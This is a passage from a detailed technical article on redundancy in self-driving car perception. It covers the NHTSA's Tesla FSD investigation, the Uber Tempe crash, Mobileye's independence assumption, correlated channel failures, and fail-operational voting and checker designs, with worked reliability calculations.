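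Developers who combine sensors, Waymo among them, can answer that disagreement is useful information. Software can weigh each sensor by how reliable it is in the current conditions. Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is in a certain spot start at 1 to 100. The radar detects 90% of pedestrians and reports one falsely 1% of the time, so a radar detection multiplies the odds by 90, to 0.9 to 1. Now suppose the camera reports nothing. In good light it misses only 2% of pedestrians, so its silence multiplies the odds by about 0.02, and the probability of a pedestrian falls to roughly 2%. In low sun it misses 60%, so its silence means little, and the probability stays at about 35%. The car should brake in the second case and probably not in the first. (The calculation assumes that, once the lighting is known, the two sensors' errors are independent.)

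The car can resolve the conflict only if it detects that glare has degraded its camera. A car with only cameras must detect this too, because it has to slow down or hand over to the driver when its view is no longer good enough.

### What the US investigation has found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is driver assistance rather than an ADS. In the investigation, EA26002, NHTSA is examining whether the software detects when glare, fog or airborne dust has degraded the cameras and warns the driver in time.

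NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the person killed as a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's records in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates degradation from glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results.

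NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The agency estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and it is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for records related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for the distances at which FSD detects objects in fog, smoke and glare. The letter does not describe the document's contents, though the title sounds damaging. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about that document. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described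 the investigation as still active in October.

The filings show that FSD sometimes failed to detect when its cameras couldn't see well enough. A driverless car with the same weakness would have no driver to compensate for it, so a developer who wants to use cameras alone needs stronger evidence than Tesla has made public that its system can detect this. The filings don't show that radar would have prevented the nine crashes, because there is no matching mileage figure from which to calculate a crash rate, and NHTSA has published no comparison with similar cars that use radar.

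Needless braking is a second, weaker test of Musk's argument. If conflict between radar and cameras were the main cause, removing the radar should have reduced it. But complaints about "phantom braking" in 2021 and 2022 Teslas grew in the months after the change. Drivers typically described the car slowing by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 affected vehicles out of 695,000, with no collisions, and finds that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the timing of the switch to cameras alone. Publicity also drove complaints, so their number is a poor measure of how often the cars braked needlessly.

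Later reports give some support to Tesla's position that better software can correct a camera system's false alarms. After software updates targeted the problem in early 2022, reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, although owners may also have stopped reporting them. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

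### When detection is not enough

A second sensor helps only if the software properly uses what it detects. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had cameras, radar and lidar. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the automated driving system (ADS) had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph. With the braking assumed in the EU regulation, it could have stopped in less than 40 metres.

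The software never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path, so it did not brake. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along a lane, although she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's developers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

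With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency action, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the ADS was in control. It relied on the test driver to step in during emergencies, but she had been looking at her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor.

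## How much does a second, independent channel reduce the risk?

The miss rates of two channels can be multiplied only if their failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not change the probability of a failure in the other. If two independent channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. A second channel looks so valuable mainly because this multiplication gives a failure rate far below any that the developer could demonstrate for a single channel with a practical amount of testing.

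### Mobileye's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells cameras, chips and driving software to carmakers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Checking a single system against that target would take more than a billion hours of data, which the paper compares to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

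The paper proposes building three subsystems instead, each engineered separately and based on a different technology, and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. The car then makes a mistake only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at the same time, either missing a real danger or reporting a false one. Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with a probability of at most *p* per hour. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so if the subsystems' mistakes are independent, the car's probability of a mistake is at most 6*p*² per hour. For that limit to be one in a billion, *p* has to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake of each kind in 77,000 hours. The paper concludes that around 10⁵ hours of data would be enough, rather than 10⁹.

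The paper assumes only that two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as independent ones would, which raises the bound to 6*cp*². If *c* is 10, each subsystem has to fail about a third as often to meet the original bound. That is tolerable, but a *c* in the hundreds would seriously weaken the argument.

Mobileye's design has two channels, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the car's surroundings. Shashua (2018), the company's chief executive, wrote in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* that fusing the sensors "is good for comfort of driving but is bad for safety". To show that each channel could drive alone, the company ran one test fleet with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar (*Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy*, 2020). In April 2022 it released a video of a car driving with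 both channels. On its web page *True Redundancy*, Mobileye claims that this approach needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data per channel, while a car that fuses its sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours after each software update.

With two channels there is no majority, so multiplying error rates works for only one kind of mistake. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects an obstacle, the developer can multiply the miss rates but has to add the false-alarm rates. Weast (2020), an engineer at Mobileye's parent company Intel, accepts this tradeoff in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, arguing that needless braking is merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers don't, so a safety case for two channels needs a separate limit on false alarms.

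### What a small correlation does

Let *p* be the probability that a channel fails in one unit of driving, such as a kilometre, and suppose both channels have the same *p*. Give each channel a variable that equals 1 if it fails in that kilometre and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of the two variables is the probability that both channels fail minus *p*², and the variance of each is *p*(1 − *p*). Their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

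P(both fail) = ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

because 1 − *p* is almost exactly 1 for a reliable channel. Dividing by *p* shows what ρ means in practice. If one channel has just failed, the probability that the other has failed too is about ρ + *p*. For rare failures, then, ρ is close to the fraction of one channel's failures that the other shares. A correlation of 0.01 means roughly that one failure in a hundred is shared, which sounds harmless.

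*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how reliable two independent perception channels must be. It starts from the German death rate for 2019, about one death per 250 million kilometres. In its most favourable case, a driverless car has to be ten times safer than that, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. The target is then 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal perception failures per kilometre. Two independent channels meet it if each fails 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ times per kilometre, or once in 71,000 kilometres.

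Now let ρ be 0.01. The term ρ*p* alone is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the joint rate is about 700 times the target. To meet the target, each channel could fail at most once in 50 million kilometres, and most of the saving in test distance would be lost. Even to keep the joint rate within twice the target, ρ could be no larger than *p*, so the channels could share only about one failure in 71,000.

The formula also shows that the constant *c* in Mobileye's paper can be large. For two equally reliable channels, *c* is about 1 + ρ/*p*, or roughly 700 in this example. It grows as the channels improve, unless ρ falls at least in proportion to *p*. If the developer halves each channel's failure rate, the fraction of failures that the channels share must also fall by at least half to keep *c* from growing.

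### Failures per frame, per hour or per pedestrian

A developer who multiplies two failure rates must first choose a unit of exposure, and the choice can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Weast supposes that each channel fails once in 10⁴ hours and concludes that both fail together once in 10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸ hours. But 10⁴ hours is 600,000 minutes, and the same calculation in minutes gives 600,000 × 600,000 = 3.6 × 10¹¹ minutes, or 6 billion hours, which is 60 times longer even though only the unit has changed.

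The calculation leaves out how long a failure lasts. Suppose each channel fails λ times per hour and each failure lasts τ hours. The camera channel is then down a fraction λτ of the time, so the radar-lidar channel starts to fail during a camera failure λ × λτ times per hour. The reverse order is equally likely, so the failures overlap 2λ²τ times per hour. If failures last one second, Weast's channels fail together once in 180 billion hours. If they last five hours, as mud on a sensor might, the channels fail together once in 10 million hours. Weast's own figure assumes that failures last half an hour, though he doesn't say so.

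A single camera frame is a particularly bad unit for counting missed detections, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame usually hides her in the next. If a channel misses her in 10% of frames and she is in view for 60 frames, treating the frames as independent gives a probability of only 10⁻⁶⁰ that the channel misses her throughout. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) notes that successive frames of sensor data are "certainly not independent" and counts objects instead. In its example, a car that meets fewer than one stationary object per 100 kilometres, and detects more than 999 in 1,000 of them in time, has fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres.

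When combining the failure rates of two channels, an encounter with an object is a better unit than a kilometre. In that example, the target is 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre. Taking its square root allows each channel 0.0032 failures per kilometre, or one in about 316 kilometres. With one object every 100 kilometres, a channel that fails this often misses 32% of the objects it meets. Even if the channels' errors on any given object are independent, both miss the same object 10% of the time, and the car has a collision every 1,000 kilometres, 100 times the target rate. This happens because both channels can fail only where there is something to detect, so their failures cluster on the same kilometres. Counted per object, each channel may miss at most 3.2%. The developer can then convert the combined rate to kilometres by multiplying it by the number of encounters per kilometre.

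### Why channels fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels from one shared cause. The cause could be a power supply, clock or map that both channels use, or the software that combines the channels' outputs. *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem*, a 2018 Ars Technica article, quotes the analyst Sam Abuelsamid's objection that fusing two systems requires a lot of new code, which brings new bugs. If the combining software fails at a rate *q*, the whole system fails at least that often, however reliable the channels are. Without a second copy, the software would have to meet the target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by itself.

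Reliability engineers have long had a simple way to allow for such causes. The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once. The joint rate is then

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

For small β and *p* this is almost the same as the correlation formula, with β in place of ρ. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, engineers estimate β from a checklist about how well they have separated the channels. For sensors, the result lies between about 1% and 10%. With β in that range, a second channel reduces the failure rate by a factor of 10 to 100, far less than the factor of 71,000 calculated by assuming independence in the German example. The checklist covers hardware, though, and can't be used to predict which scenes two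 neural networks will both misread.

Channels that share no parts can still fail together, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 is hard to detect, perhaps because of dark clothes in heavy rain at night. Each channel misses one in ten of these pedestrians, but only one in 10,000 of the others, so overall it misses about one in 900. If the two channels' errors were independent overall, both would miss the same pedestrian about once in 830,000. They actually both miss about one in 10,000, which is 83 times as many, even though their errors are independent within each group. The correlation between their errors is 0.09, and nearly all of it comes from the hard 1%.

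*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the same pattern in software. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test inputs, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The students had not copied from one another, but they tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

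The experiment, often cited against the independence assumption, does rule out exact independence. It is less damaging to Mobileye's weaker version, since ten times as many joint failures corresponds to a *c* of roughly 10. But these programs failed on average about once in 1,400 inputs, which is far too often for a driverless car. As developers fix the easy errors, those left are likely to be ones that several teams find hard, so *c* may well be larger for more reliable systems. The programs also all received the same input, so they resemble two neural networks sharing one camera more than a camera and a radar.

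### How much test data redundancy saves

Gottschalk and colleagues convert these rates into the number of camera images that people would have to label by hand. In their best case, the car drives 250 million kilometres per death and produces one usefully different frame every 10 metres, which makes 25 billion frames. They multiply this by 3 for the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, by 10 for the extra safety, and by 2 because perception may cause only half the deaths, which gives 1.5 trillion frames. They estimate that labelling one frame costs at least €0.775, for about five minutes' work at the German minimum wage. The costs below use that price for each of their results.

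| System under test | Frames to label, best case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tested directly as a whole | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two channels, independent | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 36.9 billion | €29 billion |
| Three channels, independent | 1.5 million | €1.2 million |
| Three channels, ρ = 0.01 | 5.0 billion | €3.9 billion |

If the channels were independent, an impossible task would become routine, but a correlation of 0.01 makes it almost impossible again, at least for two channels. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations that low are rare in nature. The figures are rough, and the one for two independent channels depends on the unit of exposure. The calculation squares a failure rate per kilometre and then counts 100 frames per kilometre. Squaring a rate per frame would give 5.2 million frames instead of 52 million.

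A developer who believes that ρ is low still has to prove it, and that takes about as much driving as testing the whole car. Suppose the camera channel fails *n* times during a test and the radar-lidar channel never fails at the same moment. By the zero-failure bound, the developer can be 95% confident that the channels share less than a fraction 3/*n* of the camera's failures. The joint failure rate is then below *p* × 3/*n*. But the car has to drive about *n*/*p* kilometres to collect *n* failures, so this limit is 3 divided by the distance driven, the same as if the developer had ignored the two channels and tested the whole car. For the target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the distance is 15 billion kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues get nearly the same distance, about 14 billion kilometres, from the statistical uncertainty in a measured correlation.

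So the test data alone can't justify the saving. The developer has to accept some degree of independence for other reasons, such as physics or how the engineers built the channels, and state and defend those reasons in the safety case.

Comparing the two channels on the road can still show engineers, with little effort, how often each one fails alone, because the car can save a recording whenever only one reports a pedestrian. But when both miss a pedestrian, they don't disagree, so the comparison doesn't trigger a recording. To find these cases, the developer needs a third source of information, such as people labelling the images or an extra sensor fitted to the test car only for this purpose.

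### Correlations between neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same images. They used two standard datasets, taking handwritten letters from EMNIST and tiny colour photographs from CIFAR10, which has ten classes such as ships and frogs. For each dataset, they trained pairs of small networks in all eight combinations of same or different training images, architecture and method of setting the starting weights. They repeated each combination ten times and counted each wrong label as a failure.

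Using different architectures and starting weights made almost no difference to the correlation between the two networks' errors. With the same training images, the correlation was 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on the photographs. With different training images, it fell to 0.57 or 0.58 on the letters and 0.65 or 0.66 on the photographs. Even at 0.58, when one network misread a letter, the other misread it about 62% of the time, compared with 10% for independent networks of the same accuracy.

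They then tried to make the networks' errors more independent by penalising one network for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on the letters to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost a percentage point. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but largely by adding new errors, and the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Combining more networks did little to solve the problem. In a group of five networks that each had an error rate of about 9%, all five were wrong together on about 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only a few letters in a million.

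When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were, the correlation between their errors was lowest for the most uncertain images, at 0.45 or less, and close to 1 for the most confident. Some of the confident errors may be mislabelled images that any good network would get "wrong". Apart from those, the errors the networks are most likely to share are the confident ones, so a car could not rely on low confidence as a sign that both channels might be failing.

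In the most relevant experiment, five networks classified three-dimensional models of handwritten digits from the 3D-MNIST collection, with each network seeing the models flattened into an image from a different angle. The mean correlation dropped to about 0.24, so different inputs helped much more than different architectures, which supports the general idea of using different sensors. But all five networks were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the 0.1% that their individual accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that even the lowest correlation they observed would reduce the amount of test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

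Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't transfer directly to cars. The networks were small and made mistakes on roughly 10 to 30% of the images, and five views of one digit have more in common than a photograph and a radar echo. The experiments are stronger evidence that developers have to measure independence than of what they would find on real sensors.

### The dispute over Mobileye's assumption

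Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that sensor errors are approximately independent. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. They argue that fog, rain and snow degrade both cameras and lidar, but in different ways. The camera misses real objects, while the lidar reports false ones when its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since they count misses and false alarms separately, the two sensors would rarely make the same kind of mistake. If several sensors did report false dangers in heavy fog, the car would already be driving slowly, so braking unnecessarily would do little harm.

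The comparison of cameras and radar is convincing within its scope. The comparison of cameras and lidar is weaker because fog also shortens a lidar's range and thins out its points, as Possenti and colleagues describe. A lidar with too few points on a pedestrian misses her, just as the camera does. The argument from physics also covers only weather and materials. If a child is half hidden behind a parked van, every sensor on the car has less of the child to detect.

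Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University praised the paper for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar would fail as independently as it assumed. "Someone will have to demonstrate they are true in practice, not just assume them," he told EE Times in an interview quoted by Ars Technica. EE Times also reported that Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, questioned how rare failures from software bugs would be. A bug in code that both channels use can make them fail together, even if their sensors work on different physical principles.

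Mobileye's two-channel design avoids part of Koopman's objection. Radar and lidar share a channel, so they no longer need to fail independently of each other, but the cameras must fail independently of the two together. In later material, Mobileye repeats that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities, and adds that it also builds different detection methods into each channel. For example, it finds vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between cameras. Separate development addresses shared code and shared training data well, but it is a much weaker answer to shared difficulty, because Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately.

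A company with both channels on the same car could measure how often they fail together. Engineers could label recordings by hand, collect a large set of pedestrians that the camera channel missed, and count how many the radar-lidar channel also missed. If the radar-lidar channel detected all of 300 such pedestrians, the engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of the pedestrians the camera channel misses. Mobileye's 2017 paper and its pages on redundancy argue that the channels are independent but do not give such a figure.

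### What a correlated second channel is still worth

The table below applies the formula to two channels that each fail once in 71,000 kilometres. The correlations 0.25 and 0.58 are close to those that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for networks with different views and for networks with different training images.

| Correlation | Both channels fail once in | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
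| 0 | 5 billion km | 71,000 times |
| 0.001 | 70 million km | 990 times |
| 0.01 | 7 million km | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 280,000 km | 4 times |
| 0.58 | 120,000 km | 1.7 times |

A hundredfold reduction in dangerous misses is an excellent result for any safety measure, and even a fourfold reduction could save many lives in a large fleet. But at these correlations, the developer can't justifiably claim safety over billions of kilometres from tests of a few hundred thousand. A safety case can still justifiably rely on the second channel if it assumes a pessimistic value of ρ, such as 0.1, and claims no more than a tenfold improvement.

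Some safety claims can be tested without estimating how correlated the channels' failures are. For example, engineers can switch off the front camera to test whether the radar-lidar channel could control the car alone if a stone smashed the camera. Mobileye's requirement that each channel be able to drive alone is therefore valuable even to someone who rejects its multiplication of the channels' failure rates.

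Most joint failures happen in conditions that are hard for both channels, so developers can also reduce these failures by keeping the car out of those conditions. In the earlier example, the car met one pedestrian in 100 in heavy rain at night or similar conditions, and two channels together missed one pedestrian in 10,000. A car with a single channel that stayed parked in such conditions would also miss one in 10,000. A car with two channels that stayed parked in them would miss only one in 100 million, provided that it reliably recognised the conditions it had to avoid.

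## What does the car do when its channels disagree or fail?

Suppose the camera channel reports a clear lane while the radar-lidar channel reports a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. At least one is wrong, but comparing them can't show which, because a missed pedestrian and a false alarm produce the same mismatch. On a quiet street the car can simply brake. But if the channels disagree about where the lane goes on a motorway bend, the car has to steer while it brakes, and following the wrong channel takes it off the road.

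A moving car cannot deal with a fault by switching off, as many machines can, because something has to steer it until it stops. Braking at 3 m/s² from 120 km/h takes 11 seconds and 185 metres. Engineers therefore want a driverless car to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure for at least long enough to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the word "minimal", the SAE definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest available risk. A car that has stopped just past a blind bend or across the exit of a fire station can meet the definition. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drew complaints about stranded cars almost from the start of its San Francisco service in 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive.

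### Majority voting among three channels

When two channels disagree, a third can break the tie. In triple modular redundancy, three channels each perform the whole driving task, from reading the sensors to computing steering and braking commands. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two identical voters, simple units that compare the three outputs and forward one that at least two channels support. If no two outputs match, the voters forward nothing and the car performs a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance.

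Three healthy channels rarely compute identical paths, so the voters have to accept paths that are close to each other. Suppose they allow a difference of 0.5 metres, and the three paths run 0, 0.4 and 0.8 metres to the left of the lane's centre. The middle path matches both of the others, but the outer two don't match each other. A wider tolerance would make it easier for two wrong paths to count as a majority, but a narrower one would make healthy channels disagree more often.

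Sometimes the channels produce no majority. If a lorry blocks the lane, one channel might plan to pass it on the left, another to pass it on the right, and a third to brake. Each plan could be safe, but averaging the first two would steer the car into the lorry.

Voting protects the car against any one faulty channel. It fails when a single cause makes two channels wrong in the same way, because the voters then discard the only correct output. It also gives less protection as channels stop producing output. If two have stopped, the voters forward whatever the third produces, with no other output to compare it against.

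Developers can also restrict the vote to perception, where the outputs are easier to compare. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a voter that excludes inconsistent AI perception models before the software fuses the remaining results, with a separate non-AI perception path as a fallback.

### A main driver, a checker and a fallback

Another approach is to have one system choose a path and a second system check it. Two different paths can then both pass, so healthy systems no longer have to match. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a design of this kind by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. It works in three steps:

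1. The primary system computes a path for normal driving. The fallback system runs all the time as well, and computes a path to a safe stop.
2. A monitor compares both paths with its own model of the surroundings.
3. A decision unit, which the design duplicates, forwards the primary's path if the monitor approves it, and otherwise the fallback's.

A faulty primary could send a harmless path to the monitor and a dangerous one to the decision unit. To catch this, the decision unit sends the path it received to the monitor, which checks that the two paths match.

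TTTech Auto, an Austrian supplier of vehicle safety software, sets a limit of 10⁻⁸ system failures per hour, or one in about 11,000 years of continuous driving. It reports that an exhaustive computer search of the design's failure scenarios showed the design to be safe. Such a search can find errors in the logic but can't show how often a real monitor will approve a dangerous path.

If only the primary fails, the fallback takes over. If the monitor wrongly rejects a good path, the car stops needlessly. But if the monitor stops sending output, the decision unit has no approved path to forward, and the car has to carry out its stored manoeuvre without reacting to anything new on the road. The design can also fail when every part is working, if a single misleading scene causes the primary to plan a dangerous path and the monitor to approve it.

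A check of this kind can correct many planning errors. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a fallback layer to a planner that had learned to drive from data. The layer rejected paths that left the drivable surface or crossed the predicted movements of other road users. In simulation, it cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but cases of overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. This is good evidence that the layer catches bad plans, but weak evidence that it protects pedestrians whom the car never detected, because it would have no predicted movements for them.

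BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away until the car asks for help, combines checking with voting. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car's main channel drives on data from all the sensors together. The car also computes a separate safety limit from each sensor channel and switches to a fallback path when it violates two or more of those limits. A false alarm from one sensor therefore can't trigger the switch. If only one sensor detects a real obstacle, that can't trigger the switch either, and the car depends on the main channel to respond.

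### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye's version extends the majority vote to choices with more than two options. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use lane position as an example in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The primary and the fallback each estimate where the lane is, and the guardian only classifies the primary's estimate as valid or invalid. The car uses the primary's estimate if it is valid and the fallback's if it is not. Unlike Kopetz's monitor, the guardian does not check the fallback.

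They state that if each subsystem fails with probability ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². The exact figure follows from listing the ways to end up with a wrong lane:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: ε²
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: ε²(1 − ε)
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong: ε²(1 − ε)

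The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, which is also the probability that a two-out-of-three vote on a yes-or-no question gives the wrong answer. If each subsystem fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million. In Mobileye's braking example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. The car follows the camera and radar if they agree and the lidar if they disagree, so the result is the same as in a vote.

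No single subsystem failure defeats this design, but a misleading stretch of road can. For instance, markings left over from roadworks could lead the primary into the wrong lane and also cause the guardian to accept that path. Such correlated perception errors weaken the calculation just as they weaken Mobileye's argument for two channels.

### A safety rule that a checker can compute

A checker needs a definition of "safe" that it can apply many times a second. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in 2017, provides formulas for this. The one for following another vehicle assumes the worst: the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

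*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* the speed of the car ahead, *ρ* the response time, *a* the greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the braking that the car behind will at least achieve, and *B* the hardest braking of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars travel at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 8.6 metres before it brakes and 26.0 metres while braking. The car ahead needs 17.4 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 17.2 metres. If the gap is smaller, the car behind brakes until it has stopped or the gap is safe again, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*.

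Mobileye argues that because the rule assumes the worst, the car does not have to predict what people will do, and that a car following RSS will never cause an accident. The guarantee holds only while the inputs and assumptions are right. In the same example:

| What is wrong | Gap really needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.2 m |
| The car ahead is travelling at 50 km/h, not 60 | 22.5 m |
| Worn tyres limit the car's own braking to 4 m/s² | 30.2 m |
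| The car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops at once | 34.6 m |

The checker approved a gap of 17.2 metres, but with the worn tyres the car would hit the one in front at about 37 km/h if that car braked fully. More cautious values would prevent this, but they lengthen the gap, and other drivers then cut into it. If perception misses the car ahead, the checker has no gap to compute and flags no problem.

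Checkers have a good record in aviation. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) cites the Boeing 777, which runs a second, simpler flight controller based on that of the older 747. In a car, however, interpreting the sensor data is harder than controlling the vehicle, and even a simple controller needs to know where the pedestrians are. The paper argues that a conventional checker can't at once be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, a basic lidar checker that brakes for a few nearby echoes will brake for snowflakes, but if it waits for many echoes it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is too complex to verify. The paper says RSS has the same problem because it relies on the car's full perception system.

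Their alternative requires the main system to show that the path ahead is clear, using lidar points that the sensor has signed electronically. The checker only confirms that the signatures are genuine and that the points cover the lane densely enough. If the main system has overlooked an obstacle, it will lack the points to fill that part of the lane. Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with confetti for snow, so it is far from proven on roads. The points also show only that the lane is empty now, not whether someone is about to step into it.

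### Comparing four designs

Drago and colleagues compared designs for a highway pilot, an ADS for motorways. They modelled voting, Kopetz's design, a layered design and AD-EYE. In the layered design, the main driver and the fallback each have their own checker. In AD-EYE, a supervisor sets limits for the main driver, but nothing checks the fallback.

The study models each car as a stochastic activity network, which is a set of states with random jumps between them. Each car starts out working and ends up either safely stopped or in an unsafe state. A complex unit, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and a simple unit, such as a voter, once in a million. In the baseline, 87.5% of complex units' failures are independent, and the rest have a common cause that disables two or more units together. A failed unit produces wrong output 30% of the time and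 otherwise none. The stored stopping manoeuvre works 85% of the time. For voting, the study also varies how often healthy channels disagree, from once in a million hours to once in 10,000.

| Design | Avoiding unsafe outcomes, up to 35,000 hours | Average time in service | Chance that the final stop is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 1st | 3rd | Among the lowest |
| Kopetz's design | 2nd | 5th | 2nd |
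| Voting, rare disagreement | 3rd | Top two | Among the lowest |
| AD-EYE | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Voting, occasional disagreement | 5th | Top two | Among the lowest |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | 6th | 6th | 3rd |

The designs that stay in service longest keep driving with some units already broken, which exposes them to a second failure. Kopetz's design stops at the first failure, so it spends less time in service, but it becomes safer than voting with rare disagreement as the hours accumulate.

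Disagreement between healthy channels changes the ranking most, moving voting from the longest average time in service to the shortest. It also harms safety. With the baseline inputs, channels disagree once in 10,000 hours and the stored manoeuvre fails 15% of the time, so the car reaches an unsafe state about once in 67,000 hours, which is more often than a single channel breaks down. The ranking also depends on the time horizon, and the layered design drops from first place to near the bottom if the models run until every car has stopped or crashed. That comparison matters little in practice because the models allow no repairs, and 35,000 hours is already about six years for a robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day.

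The other inputs mostly change the size of the gaps between the designs. When failures more often produce wrong output instead of silence, voting and the layered design are more likely to end unsafely. A less reliable stored manoeuvre hurts AD-EYE and Kopetz's design most, because they use it most. Changing the share of common-cause failures alters the average time in service but barely affects the ranking or the final outcomes.

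Some of the inputs are estimates agreed in an industry working group, and nobody has checked the results against real cars. The assumption that every complex unit fails equally often is particularly important, because the usual argument for a checker is that it can be simpler and more reliable than the system it checks. Two of the five authors work at TTTech Auto, which promotes Kopetz's design, although that design did not rank first on safety.

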